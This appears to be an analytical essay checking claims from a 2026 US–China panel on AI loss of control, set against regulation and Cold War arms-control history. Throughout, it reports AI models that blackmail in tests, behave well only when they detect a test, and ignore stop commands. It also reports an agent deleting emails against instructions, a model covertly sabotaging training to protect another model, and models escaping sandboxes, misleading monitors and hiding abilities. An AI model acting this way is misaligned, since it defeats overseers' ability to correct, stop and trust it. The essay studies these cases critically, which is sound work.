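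Kutasov and colleagues found the repair by trial and error. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, which only cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and carried over better to other situations. Alignment methods are improving, but their developers did not know beforehand which would work, and that is close to what Krueger meant by an open research problem.

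Even a score of zero may be misleading. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers later suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 was one of two models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, so other models may react differently. The finding is still good evidence for the detection problem, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test can pass without being safe.

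### The deleted emails

Krueger gave an example from ordinary use. He said a researcher at Meta had asked an AI to clean up an inbox, and it began deleting all the emails and kept going while the researcher repeatedly told it to stop.

The researcher was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was using OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions to act for its user. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

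Yue said the agent had forgotten the instruction to wait for approval. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software compresses what came before. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the main inbox was large enough to trigger this compression, which lost the instruction. Yue was not sure this was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and might have missed something.

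Accounts of the damage differ. The database records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford said at a conference in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". All of these accounts seem to go back to Yue's posts.

Krueger got the main events right, though he understated one, since Yue had forbidden any deletion without her approval. But he went straight from this story to systems that have "a different goal", and nothing suggests that the agent had one. It was still doing the job she had given it, but it had lost an essential condition. The incident is better evidence for Zeng's point about speed and delegation. Yue had given the agent the power to act, and it acted faster than she could intervene from her phone, though she could still stop it by getting to the machine.

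### Zeng's 94 risk classes

Zeng said that his institute had "found 94 different AI safety threat classes", and that each has a counterpart in human society. He concluded that AI learns its bad behaviour from human data and reproduces it.

The number comes from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper of which Zeng is a corresponding author. It divides AI risks into 20 groups and 94 finer categories, which the researchers used to test 22 models. They drew up the categories themselves, partly from earlier work, so "found" is not quite the right word. Thirty of the categories concern harmful content such as hate speech and invasions of privacy. Others cover industries such as finance and healthcare, or extreme dangers such as loss of control.

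The tests measured how often models fail, so they cannot show what caused the failures. Almost any kind of wrongdoing has an easily found human precedent, so the match Zeng described proves little about the cause. In reward hacking, one of the categories, an agent exploits a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. Students do this too, but a program rewarded for its score can learn the trick without having read about a cheating student. Zeng's claim is better supported for blackmail, given what Kutasov and colleagues found about fiction.

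Zeng did not mention a result that is more useful for the panel's argument. Tong and colleagues tested whether an agent obeys a human command to stop during a long task that it has a strong incentive to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 2% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in 33% of cases, and a version tuned for longer reasoning failed in all of them. But the failure rate fell among Anthropic's small models, from 39% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

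These figures may contain errors, because two other entries in the same column look like fractions rather than percentages, and companies have since released newer models. An agent that continues after being told to stop may be trying to finish its task rather than to survive. Still, the test is closer to everyday use than the blackmail scenario, and the differences in results suggest that whether a model obeys a stop command depends heavily on how its company trains it.

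### The appeal to Gödel and Turing

Zeng also offered a mathematical reason for caution. David Hilbert had hoped to put mathematics on a complete, consistent and decidable foundation, but Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that this was impossible. Zeng took this to mean that "maybe we cannot create a 100% safe AI", and called it "a scientific fact".

Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer and can express basic arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it. He also proved that such axioms cannot be used to prove their own consistency. He did not show that mathematics contains contradictions, although Zeng said that consistency "does not hold". In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

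Turing's result implies that nobody can build a perfect safety checker for all possible AI systems. An AI could be designed to run any given program in isolation and then do something forbidden only if the program stops. A checker that could correctly judge every AI safe or unsafe would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed is impossible in general.

But developers don't need one, because they can design a particular system so that a proof is possible and refuse to run any system without a proof. Engineers have already proved things about ordinary software. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, given certain assumptions about the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable advanced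 AI. Tegmark did not mention this argument when Zeng spoke.

Zeng's advice to "maximize the level of safety" is sensible for now because of practical obstacles, not because of Gödel's and Turing's results. Nobody knows how to define "harmless to people" precisely enough to prove anything about it, and a proof would also have to make assumptions about how the outside world behaves. Today's models are also far harder to reason about than seL4 because they consist of billions of numbers set by training.

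### Krueger and Zeng on what a superintelligence would do

The sharpest disagreement of the evening began when Sanders read out an old remark by Zeng that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. Zeng had asked why a superintelligence should be kind to people if people are not kind to other forms of life.

Krueger had used the same comparison to predict displacement. Zeng "respectfully" disagreed. He thought the way humans treat animals reflects what humans are like now, and that they can improve. If people became more compassionate, they could teach AI to be "super altruistic", and humans, AI and other species could live together in what he called a symbiotic society. He borrowed from Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that knowing and acting are one. On this view, an AI should do good, not just recognise it when asked.

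The two men were closer than this sounds, and both wanted more time. Zeng said that his hope depended on "a scientific breakthrough", and that current systems process information without understanding it. He supports a halt to superintelligence until there is evidence of safety. Krueger replied that the future was not yet decided and could be very good, though he still thought that the present course would probably end badly.

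Zeng and Krueger disagree about what would shape a superintelligence's values. Zeng expects it to learn them from people. Krueger expects a system with any badly specified goal to compete with people for control and resources, regardless of what it has read about kindness. Work by Kutasov and colleagues gives Zeng some support by showing that what an AI reads about AI affects how it behaves. They trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories of AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But the researchers chose and wrote those texts rather than relying on society to become kinder, and a superintelligence might not respond as today's models do.

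An altruistic AI might also be hard to control. In one simulation, Lynch and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a research task that it believed would take away another model's ability to refuse further training. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to produce such failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often they happen in everyday use. But Gemini's apparent motive was to protect the other model. Zeng's hope therefore depends on an AI whose compassion is directed at the right things and that stays honest with people when it disagrees with them. Building such an AI is the alignment problem Krueger described.

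### The best case against the argument

A sceptic can accept most of these observations and still reject the conclusion. Omohundro's reasoning applies to an agent that holds one goal over time and plans everything around it. The models in these experiments behaved differently when researchers changed their name or what they read, which one would not expect from an agent with a fixed aim of its own. Each failure also had an ordinary cause that engineers could look for, such as missing training data or a lost instruction, and Anthropic's later models did better on the blackmail test while becoming more capable. For AI to displace humanity, developers would have to lose the ability to find and fix such faults just when the systems become powerful enough for the faults to be fatal. People would also have to give those systems a great deal of power in the physical world, or fail to stop them from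 taking it.

This objection is serious, but the panel did not face it because Sanders had invited nobody who would raise it. The best answer is in Krueger's account of the detection problem. Engineers improve a product by watching it fail, which is harder when the product can recognise a test and impossible if people cannot recover from the first serious failure. Whether engineers are getting better at finding faults as fast as AI is becoming more capable is partly a factual question, and events after the panel provided new evidence.

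### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases involving Claude models, which had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case among transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

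Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. In all four cases, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In July, the company had treated the incidents as mainly operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on those statements. It also found fault with the models themselves, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued the task recklessly even when doing so could cause harm.

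The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software that outside systems then installed. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In another case, an internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but reruns suggested this was partly luck.

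Much of this supports Krueger. The agents worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and went beyond what their makers intended. Testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of the company's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the setting as simulated. Zeng could also claim some support, since people often explain away evidence that would oblige them to stop. But Anthropic could not trace the habit to a single cause in training.

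Sceptics can point out that Anthropic found no model that had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The models were overzealous in a task that people had set, and none was trying to avoid shutdown. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, though 30% is still a high rate for such a serious failure.

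The finding about concealment applies only to these four incidents, not to a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic later described the model's conduct in that case as "a severe form of dishonesty". Lindsey also mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

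METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement in October. Earlier in the year, it had assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

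The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. The review's reasoning doesn't support the view that current models are on the verge of escaping control. But if limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve, and Krueger had warned that companies were using AI to speed up that improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

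## What the Chinese speakers said about regulation and shared safety work

Late in the discussion, Sanders asked Xue what China was doing to regulate AI's risks. Xue replied that it was trying to balance innovation and safety through what he called agile and adaptive governance.

Xue used "agile governance" to mean that regulators act quickly, accept that a new rule will have gaps, and fill them later. He said officials and companies should stop "playing the game of cat and mouse" and look for risks together, and officials should reserve heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public interest. Adaptive governance means building the system in stages. According to the Pekingnology transcript, Xue said China started with general principles from the committee he chairs, then passed basic laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, and then wrote narrower rules as new products appeared.

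### How well the description fits

The Cybersecurity Law, however, took effect in 2017, two years before Xue's committee published its principles, and none of the three basic laws was written with today's AI models in mind. Xue was right that China has no single AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted one, while state media published two articles against the idea in April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the safety organisation Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

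Regulators have also been quick and fairly accommodating. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final version in July. The draft required AI output to be true and accurate, whereas the final version calls for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The 2026 rules on human-like AI changed in a similar way. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as a user considering suicide. Under the final version, the company must take "necessary intervention measures" and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

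Punishment has not always been light. In 2022 the cyberspace regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, for breaking data, privacy and cybersecurity laws. Xue might count that case as a clear danger to the public interest, but he did not explain who decides what qualifies.

### What the rules cover

| Rule | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Does it address loss of control? |
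|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (2017, revised 2026) | Network operators must secure their systems and remove banned content | Cyberspace regulator, police and other agencies | No specific duty; the revision promises state monitoring of AI risks |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Organisations must protect data according to its importance | Industry regulators, police and security agencies, with the cyberspace regulator coordinating online data | No |
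| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Companies need consent or another legal basis to use personal data; automated decisions must be fair | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | No |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Lawful training data, no banned political content, security assessments for services that could sway public opinion | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | No |
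| Interim measures on human-like AI (2026) | Protection of children and of users in crisis | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | No |
| Company safety commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Safety teams, testing before release, research on new risks | Nobody with legal power | Briefly |

At the time of the panel, China's main binding rules on AI dealt with content, privacy and user protection. The generative AI measures require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a powerful agent to automate its own AI research, a practice Krueger had just warned about, without breaking these measures.

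Political control is visible in the models too. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was "highly censored in Chinese". Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) describes a study that found that the country's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

Zeng brought up the measures on human-like AI when Sanders asked about children. He said ten ministries had issued them, but five did, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. He may have been thinking of separate rules on ethics reviews, which ten bodies issued that spring. He described the content of the measures correctly. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and require parental consent for users under 14. They cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", so they exclude tutoring software and office assistants.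 They took effect on July 15, eleven weeks after the panel.

Chinese officials have considered the risk of losing control of AI, but mostly in non-binding documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern to a safety framework published in September 2024. The framework's drafters could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The standards committee TC260 has updated the framework every year since, under the cyberspace regulator's guidance.

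TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, raises concerns similar to the panel's. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test and into real systems. But it also makes promoting innovation the "first priority". In a television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese law professor explained that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators can use it as a yardstick.

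The regulator came closer to a rule in May 2026, when it issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Nothing suggests that the panel influenced the guidelines, as Chinese agencies had already been warning since early in the year about OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

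AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

### What the companies promised and what outsiders found

Xue also mentioned voluntary commitments by Chinese companies. Seventeen signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), among them Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limits and study new risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents. The text includes no penalties and no danger level at which a company must stop.

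The updated version, which Xue said "we organized" in Shanghai in 2025, put slightly more emphasis on the most serious risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek signed the first version but was missing from the second. Xue did not mention this. The article also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled it, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

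The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− and DeepSeek an F. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47, compared with 2.66 for Anthropic, the leader. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so the gap is not simply national. All three Chinese companies got an F for existential safety, but so did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and no company got better than a D+.

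The index is not independent of the panel, because Tegmark leads the institute that publishes it and Krueger and Zeng were two of the seven reviewers. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A low grade may therefore partly reflect how little a company disclosed.

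None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework of its own. The reviewers thought the companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation, and described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". A weakness of Xue's cooperative model is that neither companies nor officials have to act on loss of control if companies wait for instructions and officials prefer voluntary guidance.

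Government tests give a more direct view of the models, although CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible than leading American ones to "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In 2026 it reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.2 appeared to resist this better than other Chinese open models, but would still help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. According to CAISI, British and American testers also found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks.

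These tests mostly cover misuse by people. Concordia AI, which monitors models from China and elsewhere, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to a headline in AI Safety in China.

### Tegmark's sandwiches and American law

Tegmark complained that AI was the only thing in America "less regulated yet powerful than sandwiches". If he ran a sandwich shop, he said, a health inspector who found rats in the kitchen could close it, but couldn't stop him from selling AI girlfriends to 10-year-olds, an AI that taught terrorists to make bioweapons, or a superintelligence he couldn't control.

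He exaggerated, but his main point was correct. On April 29, 2026, no federal law required a company to obtain a licence or pass a safety test before releasing an AI model. President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Other laws did apply. Knowingly helping terrorists build a weapon is a crime, whatever the tool. Federal law requires companies to get parental consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13. Bereaved families were also suing AI companies. In California, a law in force since January 2026 required companion chatbot operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Another California law required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, including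 a loss of control that causes injury or death. This second law addresses the panel's subject more directly than any rule in the table above, but it mainly requires disclosure and does not make developers get official approval before a release.

Tegmark wanted AI companies to face safety standards like those for sandwich shops, drug makers and carmakers, but these three industries are regulated differently. A sandwich shop needs a licence and inspections, but nobody approves each recipe. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall. Drug makers must convince a regulator that a product is safe and effective before they sell it. If Krueger is right that the first serious failure might be irreversible, only the drug approach fits, because nobody can recall an AI system that has escaped control.

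In June, soon after the panel, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The order showed that the government could stop a release, but it was an emergency measure taken after launch and gave companies no standard to meet beforehand.

China already had something closer to an inspection, because companies must register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. But Singer and colleagues found that the required assessments mainly check for politically sensitive content, so they can miss other hazards.

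### Why international efforts fall short

Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together on AI as they had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered "not enough and not very effective". He called the existing work fragmented, listing the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, a UN scientific panel, a UN dialogue planned for July, and regional and bilateral efforts.

He gave three reasons: the risks are very uncertain, technology moves faster than governance, and geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design safeguards together. The uncertainty shows in China, where a state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a modest priority while Zeng wanted superintelligence stopped. Governments that disagree about the danger will not make the same sacrifices to avoid it. The speed of technology is a bigger problem for treaties than for national rules, because China's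 regulator can revise its guidance every year, while a treaty among many countries usually takes much longer.

Geopolitics can hinder shared safety work. The US blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. Scientists are still allowed to talk to the academy, but it is unclear how much they can discuss on technical subjects, and AI Frontiers expects this to discourage contact.

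Krueger gave Sanders a simpler explanation, "a lack of interest and a lack of will". Unlike Xue's list, this accounts for the governments' motives. Both want the economic and military benefits of AI, and each may prefer weak rules even when it understands the risk. Xue's three obstacles make the failure look like nobody's fault, which is easier for a government adviser to say.

### What a safe zone could contain

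Xue rejected the idea of a US–China race but accepted that the two countries are rivals. He proposed that they find "safe zones" where cooperation serves both, starting with AI safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He said scientists could work together on standards, technology and protocols. A week later, the Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, added mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk to the proposal. Neither version includes a first project or an institution to run it.

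Testing is probably the easiest place to start. To check whether an agent obeys a command to stop, researchers need a set of tasks and a way to score the results, and neither reveals how to build a stronger agent. Researchers already share some testing tools. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, to evaluate Chinese and foreign models in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers loss-of-control assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluations. A developer can train a model to pass a known test, so each side would have to keep some test scenarios secret while sharing methods and scores.

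Reports of accidents would also be useful. Anthropic's 2026 incidents happened because a setup error left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. A laboratory in Shanghai could check for the same mistake without learning anything about how Claude works. Chinese developers have accidents to report as well, since Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August. The reports would have to leave out working attack code and unfixed software flaws.

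Shared monitoring could build on Concordia AI's platform, which tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Common measurements would reduce uncertainty, the first obstacle Xue named.

Alignment methods are harder to classify, because training a model to follow its makers' intentions also makes it a better product, so a company might hesitate to share them with a competitor. Anthropic still published the training method that reduced blackmail in its models. Publishing is also legally safer, because US export controls generally do not cover published research, while private work with a blacklisted institute could violate them.

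Some things clearly do not belong in a safe zone. Sharing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would hand over the whole system. A set of test questions and answers about biological weapons could serve as a manual. Even ordinary access to a model can let another developer copy its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the first one's answers. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and the copied data would therefore contain few answers to them. Joint testers would need limits on how many answers they could collect and keep.

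Any help with safety saves a rival time and money that it can spend on building more powerful AI, but the help may still be worthwhile if an accident on the rival's side would hurt both. American officials accepted this reasoning during the Cold War when they let the Soviet Union know about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The two sides would first have to agree on what safety means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and TC260 counts illegal output and foreign export controls among the risks in its framework. A joint standard would therefore have to specify a particular failure, such as ignoring a command to stop. Even a good standard would not require anyone to stop building a model that failed it.

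### The AI divide

Finally, Xue proposed that the United States and China help poorer countries gain access to AI. He found it frightening to imagine a world in which a few countries and companies hold the most powerful tool and the rest are "impoverished with nothing".

This is also Chinese foreign policy. China co-founded a group at the UN to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and it has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively planned for Shanghai. AI Frontiers finds that Beijing's international efforts increasingly focus on spreading AI and give lower priority to the most serious safety risks. Spreading AI could benefit both poorer countries and Chinese companies looking for customers.

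The proposal also conflicts with the panel's main concern. The cheapest way to spread advanced AI is to publish the weights, as many Chinese companies do, but users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix every copy. TC260 acknowledges both problems. Access through a company's own servers is easier to control, but it leaves poorer countries dependent on that company.

Nobody on the panel mentioned that Sanders's data center bill would work against Xue's position. The bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, including many developing countries that have never tried to build superintelligence.

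### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

Zeng's most specific request was that people never let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He had made the same case to the Security Council in 2023. On the panel, he said there is a world consensus that AI is becoming much more powerful and is already hard to control, and concluded that "there is no reason" to let it make that decision.

He did not mention the best precedent. On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022. The understanding shows that the two governments can agree on a limit to AI despite their rivalry, but this limit was unusually easy to agree on because neither leader wanted a machine to make that decision for him. The understanding also did not include Russia, which has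 more nuclear warheads than any other country.

The understanding is also narrow, since it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system could make a similar mistake with a more convincing explanation, and a president with only minutes to decide might follow its advice and so be only formally in control. Zeng had described this problem earlier in the evening, when he warned that AI can work too fast for people to spot the danger.

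A broader agreement could require people to check an attack warning against a separate system that does not use AI. But neither government is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command software, and the Lima understanding includes no way to verify compliance. Each side has to rely on the other's interest in keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

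## Whether rival powers can agree to limit AI

Halting superintelligence would require far more of the US and China than their Lima understanding on nuclear weapons did, because both governments want more powerful AI and each would need to know that the other had stopped. The panelists thought such an agreement was possible, mainly because of what happened in the Cold War.

Sanders was the first to make the comparison with nuclear war, which he said Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev understood would be bad for both their countries, whatever their differences. He said losing control of AI would be just as bad for the United States and China. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reports that he called for a "comprehensive" AI treaty in September 2026, again citing Reagan and Gorbachev.

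Tegmark added that the two leaders did not deeply trust each other. But Moscow and Washington each knew that a nuclear attack on the other would be suicide, and each knew that the other knew it. He expected similar reasoning about AI once American and Chinese security officials realised that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. Neither government wants to lose power to a machine, so both would have reason not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone else from building it.

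Tegmark's argument mixes up deterrence and disarmament. Neither superpower launched its missiles, because the other would have seen them coming and fired back, so deterrence required no inspectors. Giving up missiles was harder, since a side that secretly kept some would have gained an advantage, and Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to it only with inspections. Stopping work on superintelligence is more like giving up missiles. A government that doubted the danger could carry on in secret, and its rival might not find out until it was too late. Shared interest can replace trust, as Tegmark said, but only if each side can see what the other is doing.

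Krueger was answering the claim that nothing can stop AI, which he calls the "myth of inevitability". He said nobody could convince him that the US government had told China that AI was out of hand and proposed stopping it together. There had indeed been little official contact. China Books Review's *Before parity* mentions only one official dialogue devoted to AI under President Biden, in Switzerland. Krueger's point rebuts the claim that cooperation has failed, but it doesn't show that a serious attempt would succeed.

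### Is there a race?

Xue told the panel that people should first drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China. Many leading companies come from those two countries, he said, but a disruptive invention could change the field entirely. He saw a global contest to build the best model that is also safe, reliable and useful.

China's own plans fit this description poorly. In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and described AI as a new focus of international competition. The office responsible for carrying out this New Generation AI Development Plan set up Xue's committee in 2019, and the committee takes its name from the plan. Beijing does want to lead, but *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good*, a Washington Examiner editorial about the data center moratorium,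 exaggerates when it claims that Chinese firms have "unlimited support from the state to pursue total AI supremacy".

It is less clear what China wants to lead in. A State Council plan from August 2025, known as "AI Plus", aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices among people and businesses by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Neither plan makes superintelligence a goal, but at least one large Chinese company does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

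The American government is just as open about competing. The title of its 2025 AI plan begins "Winning the Race". Companies encouraged this thinking. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke has noticed that laboratories often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, though the fiercest pressure seems to come from other laboratories (*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg, 2026).

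Xue's account fits the companies better than the governments. Two governments that each want to lead and fear the other's progress are in a race, even if one of their advisers dislikes the word. But the United States and China could stop competing to build AI that nobody can control and still compete to put AI into factories and hospitals. Tegmark proposed this when he said the two countries would put their efforts into curing cancer and becoming economically and militarily strong.

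### A two-state example

Some simple arithmetic helps to show what the two camps disagree about. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to halt. Winning alone is worth 10, a mutual halt 6, an even chance of winning 5, and falling behind 0. If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which is worth −100 to both states. Each state can then expect the following:

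| | If the other side halts | If the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This state halts | 6 | −100*p* |
| This state races | 10 − 110*p* | 5 − 105*p* |

A state that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, for an expected value of 10 − 110*p*. That exceeds the 6 it would get by halting along with its rival only when *p* is below 4/110, or about 3.6%. A state that thinks the danger is higher has no reason to race if its rival has halted. But if the rival is racing, joining in raises the state's expected value by 5(1 − *p*) whenever *p* is below 1, because halting alone would give up the prize and leave the danger in place.

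When the danger is 10%, each state gets 6 if both halt and −5.5 if both race. Either outcome can last, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. When the danger is below 3.6%, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer halting together to racing each other.

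Shared belief in the danger can therefore keep a halt stable, as Tegmark argued, if each side can tell that the other has halted. But both sides must hold that belief. If American leaders put the danger at 10% and Chinese leaders at 1%, China will race, and the United States will then race too, even though it expects a terrible result. This may be close to the real situation, since the Chinese think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

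However, a state does not need to be certain that its rival will halt. If the danger is 10%, halting is the better choice as long as the state sees at least a 39% chance that its rival will halt too. At 5% it needs a 76% chance, and at 20% only 18%. Katzke and Futerman make the same point without these numbers in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation" because an uncontrolled race is so much worse than a joint halt.

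These results depend on the payoffs. If winning alone were worth 30, a state would do better to race against a halted rival as long as the danger was below about 18%. The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer made both sides hurry, and this raised the danger from 10% to more than about 14%, a state would do better to halt even while its rival raced.

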